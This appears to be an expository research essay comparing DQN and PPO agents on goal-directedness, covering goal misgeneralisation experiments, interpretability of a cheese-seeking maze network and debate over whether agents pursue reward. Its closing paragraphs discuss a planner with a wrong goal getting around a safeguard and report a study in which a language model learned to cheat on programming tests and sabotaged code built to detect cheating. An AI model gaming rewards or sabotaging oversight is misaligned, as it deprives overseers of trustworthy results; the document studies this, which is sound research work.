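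Their next test is more relevant to DQN because it used Q-learning, although with a table of Q-values instead of a network. In the game, Taxi, a taxi has to collect a passenger and deliver them to their destination. A classifier learned to distinguish policies trained on sparse rewards from policies trained on rewards in every state. But when they changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, its ratings hardly changed. The classifier may have been measuring how often a policy stayed in one place. Xu and Rivera call these results inconclusive.

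The paper also tests a version of the method on the language model Llama 2. A classifier could tell from the model's activations whether fine-tuning had used feedback on every token (a piece of text) or on only one or ten random tokens. These kinds of feedback are analogous to dense and sparse rewards, but detecting which was used doesn't show that the model has a goal.

### Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

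*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that measures based only on what a system does could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because it would be very effective at reducing the flow of water. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock doesn't meet this definition because it would be no different if the pipe were wider.

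They also use a mouse as an example, this time standing on ice. It moves the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the opposite way the other 25%. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse should choose right. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, it should choose left. A mouse that learns about the change and switches to left passes the test.

A further intervention identifies the mouse's goal by making its position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. The mouse should then stop adapting to how slippery the ice is, which would show that it sought its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into algorithms and prove that the algorithms correctly identify decisions and goals if, among other assumptions, every agent responds optimally to each change.

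We could test a DQN or PPO agent by reversing the controls in Breakout so that the command for left moves the paddle right. A frozen policy trained on the normal controls will keep choosing left when the ball falls to the left, and will miss it. If training starts again with the reversed controls, the agent can learn to choose right. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but say that the frozen policy in general isn't one, and this conclusion is the same for DQN and PPO.

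They treat a thermostat the same way. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its design process pass together. The tree that Everitt, one of the paper's authors, used as an example in 2019 would probably pass only if we count evolution as part of the system.

Some policies could pass such a test even with frozen weights. The policy with memory that learned which of two levers gave rewards would change its choices if the better lever changed between games. It adapts only to the kind of change its training prepared it for, so it might pass a test with the levers and fail one with reversed controls.

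Kenton and colleagues also analyse a simple actor-critic system, in which a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor picks the action with the highest estimate. This system resembles DQN's network and argmax more than it resembles PPO, whose critic only estimates the value of states. They find that the critic and the actor are separate agents. The critic's goal is to predict rewards accurately, and the actor's goal is to get a high estimate. Treating only the critic as an agent would imply that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, which they consider wrong. Someone who calls a DQN agent a mere predictor because its network only predicts returns would be making a similar mistake.

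MacDermott and colleagues object that the causal test depends on how one draws the model. The test needs special variables that describe how the world works, such as how slippery the ice is. If one leaves them out of the model of the same mouse, the algorithm finds no agent. They also prefer a measure of degree to a yes-or-no answer. But they accept that MEG has the opposite weakness, because it measures behaviour only under the usual conditions, and they suggest also calculating it after interventions.

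### Goal-directedness and ability

A policy may score badly because it isn't pursuing the goal, or because it is no good at the task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a model's results with what its own abilities should allow:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of its abilities − random return)

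In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. A separate task tests how accurately the model measures a block when that is all it has to do, and a simulation uses this accuracy to calculate an expected tower height. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulation predicts 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that measures badly but makes full use of its measurements would score 1.

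Most of the models tested in early 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one part of a larger job.

It is hard to see how to apply this measure to a frozen Breakout agent, since nobody can ask it to do part of the task separately. One could treat the accuracy of a DQN's Q-values as its ability, but the agent always picks the action with the highest Q-value, so every DQN agent would make full use of its ability by definition.

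*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) goes back to measuring performance. It scores agents in grid worlds by how many of their actions are optimal and by how far their action probabilities are from those of the optimal policy. Accuracy fell as the grids got larger and had more obstacles. The agents may have been less directed at the goal in large grids, or large grids may simply be harder. Everitt and colleagues wanted to avoid this confusion.

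*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that neither behaviour nor internal states can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. The cliff experiments give this view some support, because one policy scored either 2.4 or 26.1 depending on which goals the researchers considered. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness provided by a chosen set of variables, and say that a low score doesn't rule out a goal. But two people who agree on the variables, the class of utility functions and the environment should get the same score, apart from calculation errors.

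### The same probabilities give the same score

None of these measures of behaviour can distinguish a DQN agent from a PPO agent if both choose every action with the same probability in every state. The formula for MEG depends on the policy only through its action probabilities.

Suppose a DQN agent chooses between two actions and moves at random 20% of the time. It takes the action with the higher Q-value in the other 80% of cases and in half of its random moves, so 90% of the time overall. A PPO agent that gives the same action a probability of 0.9 has the same policy. If that action is the better one, both agents score 0.37, even though the DQN agent compares predicted returns and the PPO agent has no such predictions.

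Reversing the controls wouldn't distinguish the agents either. If the two frozen policies agree in every state, they also agree in the states they reach after the change. To tell the agents apart, someone would have to look inside them, edit them or resume their training.

In practice, two separately trained agents won't have exactly the same policy, so a behavioural measure may give them different scores. The difference could come from something as trivial as how they select actions. A DQN agent that always takes the better of two actions scores 0.69, while a PPO agent that samples that action with probability 0.9 scores 0.37. Setting the PPO agent to always take its most probable action raises its score to 0.69 without changing its weights.

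### The experiment proposed in 2019

Mikulik suggested using the choices of DQN and PPO agents to compare how coherent their preferences are. No published study appears to have done this. Xu and Rivera came fairly close with their Taxi policies, but they used tables instead of deep networks and didn't train any PPO agents. MacDermott and colleagues compared policies in their cliff experiments, but the policies differed in their randomness or reward, not in their training algorithm.

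The experiment would need little compute. One version would use a small grid with five kinds of prize, each worth a different number of points. Each game would offer two prizes and end when the agent took one. After training, the experimenter would test the agents on all ten pairs, including some left out of training, because an agent could learn the right choice for each training pair separately.

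The simplest sign of incoherence is a cycle, such as choosing red over green, green over blue, and blue over red. An agent with a consistent ranking would have no cycles. Five prizes form ten groups of three, and an agent that settled each pair by tossing a coin would average 2.5 cycles.

A more demanding test would vary the distance to each prize. With gamma at 0.9, a 2-point prize three steps away is worth about 1.46. A 3-point prize is worth about 1.59 at six steps and 1.43 at seven, so the agent should switch to the nearer prize when the other is seven steps away. An agent that switches at four steps on one side of the grid and at nine on the other isn't weighing points against delay consistently. On a grid this small, the experimenter could also calculate MEG for the training reward and for any other way of valuing the prizes.

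Several differences between the agents would have to be removed first:

- **Rewards.** The original DQN counted every positive reward as 1, which would make all five prizes equal.
- **Choice of action.** Both agents should take their top action, with no random moves.
- **Skill.** The agents should earn about the same average return, because a better player will usually look more coherent.
- **Networks.** Both should have the same layers up to the output, and the experimenter should train each kind many times.
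- **Entropy bonus.** PPO's bonus could push its policy towards the kind that MEG predicts best, so the experimenter should try PPO with and without it.

It would also be useful to train a third network to copy the DQN agent's choices without predicting returns. If the copy is exact, it should get the same result as the original on every behavioural test.

If the DQN agents were more coherent, this would support Mikulik's suspicion that learning to predict returns gives an agent a more unified objective. It wouldn't show that they search, since the copy would be just as coherent. If there were no difference, what the outputs represent would matter little for behaviour, at least in tasks like this one, which would strengthen Everitt's case for ignoring it.

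PPO agents might also do better because training updates keep changing a DQN agent's preferred actions, so some of its choices between similar prizes may depend on when training stopped. The experimenter could check this by testing networks saved at several points late in training. If the cycles involve different prizes each time, and mostly prizes of similar value, they probably come from noise in the Q-values. If the same cycle among prizes worth 1, 3 and 5 points keeps recurring, the agent has a stable pattern of choices that no single ranking of the prizes can explain.

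## What the classification predicts outside the training conditions

In 2019, Everitt and Mikulik cared whether DQN counts as an optimiser because they wanted to predict how agents behave outside their training conditions. Everitt expected a DQN agent to keep pursuing the score wherever its Q-function stayed accurate, even though it doesn't search. He compared it with a planner that uses a learned model of its environment to predict the return from different courses of action. The planner's mesa-objective is expected return, but its model may be accurate only in situations like those in training. Where the model fails, an observer who knows the objective can predict little about what the planner will do.

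Mikulik agreed about the planner but thought the example supported his own view. Anyone who knows that the planner relies on a learned model can expect problems where that model is wrong.

Everitt's prediction about DQN depends heavily on the Q-values being accurate in the new situation. If they are, choosing the action with the highest Q-value earns a high return almost by definition. It is harder to say when they will be accurate, and what the agent will do when they aren't. The agent might lose its competence, or it might skilfully pursue the wrong goal.

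### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that kept their skills in new conditions but appeared to pursue something other than the reward they had trained on. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In their video game experiments, they trained the agents with PPO, using networks without memory, normally for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels.

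In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. Although the reward function was correct, going right had earned the same reward as going to the coin in every training level.

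Agents ignored the coin much less often if it had been in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. Nobody could have predicted which of these results would occur just from knowing that an agent is a PPO policy or that it does no search.

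Langosco and colleagues used the agents-and-devices method of Orseau and colleagues to distinguish pursuit of a wrong goal from incompetence. A policy counts as misgeneralising if it earns little reward but a goal still explains its moves better than a mechanical rule does. They tried this on routes they had constructed in a small grid. Routes to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while routes that wandered mostly at random had a probability of about 0.07. The calculation is impractical for large games, so for CoinRun they looked for a plausible goal that fitted the agents' behaviour.

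The agents might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to go right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. The critic, however, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. In 950 images from different stages of the levels, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.

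An observer who took the critic's values to be the agent's objective would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. This illustrates Mikulik's warning about evaluations that become decoupled from the rest of the system, although PPO's critic never chooses actions. A DQN agent's actions can't diverge from its Q-values in this way, because the argmax always selects the action with the highest Q-value. The agent could still run past the coin if the Q-values for going right were too high.

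A planner might have run past the coin too. Suppose it learned to predict rewards from the same levels, which don't show whether the 10 points come from touching the coin or from reaching the end. If it learned to predict the reward at the end of the level, it would search for the best route there even when the coin was somewhere else.

### Keys and chests

Barnett proposed a simple game in 2019 to show how an agent could acquire the wrong goal. The agent walks around a maze containing keys and chests. It needs a key to open each chest, and earns reward only for opening chests. If keys are scarce in training, collecting them is a good way to earn reward, so the agent may learn to collect keys even when it has no use for more.

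Langosco and colleagues built a version of this game with twice as many chests as keys in the training mazes and twice as many keys as chests in the test mazes. In the test mazes, the agent could use only half the keys, but it made detours to collect all of them before it opened the last chest, and these detours delayed the remaining reward.

"It wants keys" is a short and fairly accurate description of this behaviour. But Barnett's simple rule of following walls and approaching any visible key could produce it too, without any search. One detail fits his explanation well. The game displays the keys the agent has already collected in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those. An agent that wants to own keys has no reason to chase the ones it already has, but an agent that moves towards anything that looks like a key would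 do exactly this. (A planner that mistook the display for part of the maze would make the same error, so the detail doesn't rule out search.)

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar game to study how the choice of training levels affects the result. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake still opens chests, so its behaviour is close to what the designers want. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, it usually makes long detours. If levels of the second kind are rare, the detours barely reduce its average return, and ordinary training does little to correct them.

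The paper's remedy is to train the agent more on levels where it has high *regret*, meaning that it gets much less reward than it could. An agent that hoards keys has high regret in levels with many keys, so training concentrates on the levels that expose the mistake. In the experiments, this made agents more robust to goal misgeneralisation, though they didn't always learn the best policy.

### Inside a network that looks for cheese

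Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained with the cheese anywhere in a larger region around the corner did better when it appeared elsewhere, but location still influenced them until the region was quite large.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of these PPO networks, which had trained with the cheese in the top right 5 by 5 squares. They collected 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner separate. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so that is the accuracy of always predicting "cheese". A formula using three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy.

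One of those distances was the straight line from the fork to the cheese, which helped to predict the network's choice even after the researchers controlled for the length of the actual path. An agent that compared routes should choose by the number of steps, since walls can make the path to nearby cheese long. The researchers suggest that seeing cheese close by triggers the network to pursue it. They describe the network as having several goals that depend on context, which is more informative than either "it wants cheese" or "it wants the corner".

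The researchers then looked for channels in the network that track the cheese's location. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels had high activations at that location. To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with ones from another maze. The network's most probable move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

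Mini and colleagues could even redirect the network by setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value. The mouse then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This is a little like the planner in the two-state task, which changed its behaviour after one edit to its stored reward. But the control was only partial. Places far from the route to the top right corner were harder to target, and moving the cheese itself worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in other ways.

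They also recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting that change made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it a second time didn't make the network more likely to go there. With a similar edit for the corner, adding the change attracted the network to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. If the network simply weighed two goals against each other, one would expect both adding and subtracting to work in each case.

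These results complicate Mikulik's contrast between DQN and policy optimisation, because this PPO network represents where the cheese is, and that representation influences its moves. But the study doesn't establish how the network turns the cheese's location into a route. It may search by comparing routes, or it may have learned a way of moving towards the represented location that works in most mazes.

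Chance can also partly determine which target a network learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, it went to the gem 89% of the time, as if colour mattered more to it than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examined this preference by training many PPO agents in simplified 5-by-5 mazes. The paper attributes the preference to agents detecting the object through one of the image's colour channels. Which channel they use is arbitrary, and repeating the training with a different random seed can change what an agent prefers, even when the reward and training algorithm stay the same.

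### What happens to DQN agents

Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing DQN agents for goal misgeneralisation, as Langosco and colleagues did with PPO agents. Other researchers have changed the rules or appearance of a game and measured how much DQN's score falls. These experiments test Everitt's condition that the Q-function generalises, but usually can't show which goal an agent is pursuing.

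In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained an improved version of DQN to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves along the lines of a grid and scores by covering each segment for the first time. They then made small changes to the board that the agent could never have seen in training. In one example, they filled in a single segment before the game began. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell to about a tenth of the usual amount.

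Filling in a few segments or moving the starting position hurt the agent's performance most. The agent mostly stood still, and often lost without covering a single segment. Agents trained on the changed games earned 77% and 90% of the normal reward, so the changes didn't make the games much harder in themselves. More varied training also helped here. An agent that started each training game with 50 random moves earned nearly twice as much reward on the changed boards.

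The Q-function did not generalise in these tests. In the normal game, its estimates were too low about as often as they were too high, but on the changed boards it consistently overestimated the return. Witty and colleagues found that the agent played worst where it overestimated most, and they infer that its choice of actions depends on how well it judges a state. But part of this relationship follows from the definition of the error, which is the predicted return minus the return the agent actually gets. If an agent plays worse while its predictions stay the same, its overestimate grows, whatever caused the worse play.

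*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested DQN and PPO on the same altered Atari games. Most of the changes make a game easier or affect only its appearance. The average scores in the table leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| Game | Change | DQN before | DQN after | PPO before | PPO after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
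| Pong | opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 | −15 | 18 | −15 |
| Breakout | all bricks red | 123 | 144 | 391 | 413 |
| Breakout | paddle and ball red | 123 | 4 | 391 | 4 |
| Freeway | all cars stopped | 27 | 0 | 31 | 8 |
| Kangaroo | no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 | 19 | 13,525 | 0 |

People coped far better than the agents with altered games. Blüml and colleagues had more than 120 volunteers practise one game each and then play its altered version. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games tested.

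In Pong, agents misjudge the ball when the opponent stops moving because they have learned to rely on the opponent's paddle. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's position shows roughly how high the ball is. An earlier method of highlighting the important parts of the screen marked the ball and both paddles, which gave the impression that PPO agents were using all three sensibly.

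A low score doesn't show that an agent has the wrong goal, although Blüml and colleagues call these policies misaligned. Someone taking the intentional stance could say that the Pong agent still wants points but is mistaken about where the ball is. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to reach her joey but can also score by punching monkeys. Agents that score nothing once the monkeys are gone might have been pursuing monkeys all along, or they might be unable to do anything useful on the unfamiliar screens. One would have to watch where the agents go to distinguish these explanations.

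The DQN and PPO agents failed in much the same way, even though only DQN predicts returns and compares them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training algorithm, because the DQN agents came from another research group and their networks may have been different. But it provides no evidence that storing Q-values keeps an agent pursuing the score when the game changes.

### Wrong goals with and without search

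Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation and that goal misgeneralisation can occur without it. A policy that has learned to run right and jump over obstacles can run past a coin without any internal search. Conversely, a network could search internally for ways to achieve the objective its designers intended.

Barnett concluded from this that researchers should worry about what he called malign generalisation, in which a trained system does something so bad after deployment that complete failure would have been better. Whether the system searches is then secondary. Langosco and colleagues likewise consider a wrong goal potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to cause very bad outcomes. But when a commenter asked Barnett for a realistic example without search, he conceded that he hadn't argued the point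 adequately.

Search would probably make a wrong goal more dangerous, because it can find new ways to reach that goal. Suppose a CoinRun level ends in a gap too wide to jump, with a crate nearby, and no training level contained a crate. A policy that has learned to run and jump will probably fall into the gap. A planner with an accurate model of crates could find a plan to push the crate into the gap and walk across. If both agents are wrongly aiming for the end of the level, only the planner gets there. In a more serious setting, the obstacle might be a safeguard, and the planner might find a way around it.

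Everitt's objection limits this argument, since a planner can find the crate solution only if its world model is right about crates. Learned responses can also generalise to new situations without search. PPO agents, for example, complete CoinRun levels they have never seen. It is plausible that search makes a wrong goal more dangerous, but Langosco and colleagues did not test this by comparing a searching agent with a non-searching one that had learned the same wrong goal.

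### When an agent must contain a world model

If planning requires a world model, it would help to know which agents have one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently general agents do, in the sense that someone can work out the model from the agent's choices.

The theorem concerns agents that receive a goal as input and can achieve many different goals, including ones that take many steps. If such an agent succeeds almost as often as the best possible agent, its choices can be used to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each state. These estimates become more accurate as the goals require more steps and the agent gets better at achieving them.

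Suppose a lever works 70% of the time, and someone asks an agent to pull it 100 times and to bet beforehand on whether it will work more than 50 times. A competent agent bets that it will. If the number is 90 instead of 50, the agent bets that it won't. The questioner can learn the probability from these bets, without the agent stating it, by varying the number until the agent changes its bet, which will happen close to 70.

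An ordinary DQN or PPO policy trained on one reward doesn't meet the theorem's main condition. The CoinRun agent, for example, has no input for a goal, so one can't give it a different goal and observe what it chooses. Richens and colleagues also prove that one can't recover a world model from the choices of an agent that acts only for immediate results. The theorem further assumes that the environment has fixed rules, that the agent can observe the environment's full state, and that every state is reachable from every other.

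Exact Q-values for a single known reward are not enough to recover a prediction of which state comes next. Subtracting the immediate reward from a Q-value and dividing by gamma gives only the average value of the next state. An average of 1 could mean that the next state is certainly worth 1, or that it is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2.

An agent can satisfy the theorem's conditions without searching. For example, a table with a good action for every combination of state and goal would satisfy them. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain information about how the world works, but not how the agent stores or uses that information. It also covers only the environment in which the agent is competent, so it doesn't guarantee anything about what happens when the rules change.

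### Whether agents come to pursue reward

The wrong goals described so far were things that correlated with reward in training, such as the end of the level, keys or a corner. An agent might also come to pursue reward itself, even if it could get it without doing the task. *Reward is not the optimization target*, by Alexander Turner, who supervised the maze study, argues that reward is unlikely to become the main goal of an agent trained with a policy gradient method such as PPO.

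Turner's argument starts from the premise that reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens computations such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. If the robot wasn't thinking about the button, the presses don't strengthen any thoughts about it. The robot could later find out how the button works and still have no desire to press it.

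Turner argues that training on reward need not favour agents that pursue reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training also selects for reaching red objects. CoinRun fits this argument, since its agents learned to pursue the end of the level and gave up reward to get there.

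But CoinRun doesn't test the case that worries Turner's critics, because its agents don't model the training process. In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano argued that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world could do better by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour the first approach over time. He thought an agent could keep aiming at the task only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, which is a very strong condition.

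Lukas Finnveden gave an example of how they might differ. If people rate a model's answers, the model can almost always do slightly better by working out what will get the highest rating. Steve Byrnes replied that a slight advantage may not be enough, because other features of training can favour a policy that gets slightly less reward. An agent that already values the task might also avoid situations that would change its values. Much of this dispute is about whether training would involve enough exploration, and last long enough, to replace an early goal with one that gets more reward.

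Other critics point out that PPO can train a policy with memory that tracks reward even when its weights are frozen, as in the two-lever game. They conclude that "PPO agents don't optimise reward" is too strong as a general rule. It is less clear that such a policy is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because getting the reward and doing the task are the same thing in that game.

The essay's argument only partly applies to DQN. Turner accepts that methods which pass value back from one state to earlier ones can, with enough exploration, make an agent travel any distance for a large reward, but he replies that real agents don't explore that thoroughly. However, DQN keeps old experiences in its replay memory and trains on them repeatedly, so a single accidental discovery of an easy reward could affect many later updates. The essay doesn't settle the empirical question of whether this makes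 DQN agents more inclined than PPO agents to pursue reward.

Language models provide some evidence about agents that do understand how rewards work. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat and also began to behave badly in other settings, for example by sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but much of the other bad behaviour disappeared. The rewards and the cheating were similar in both cases, so neither would have been enough to predict the model's behaviour in other settings.
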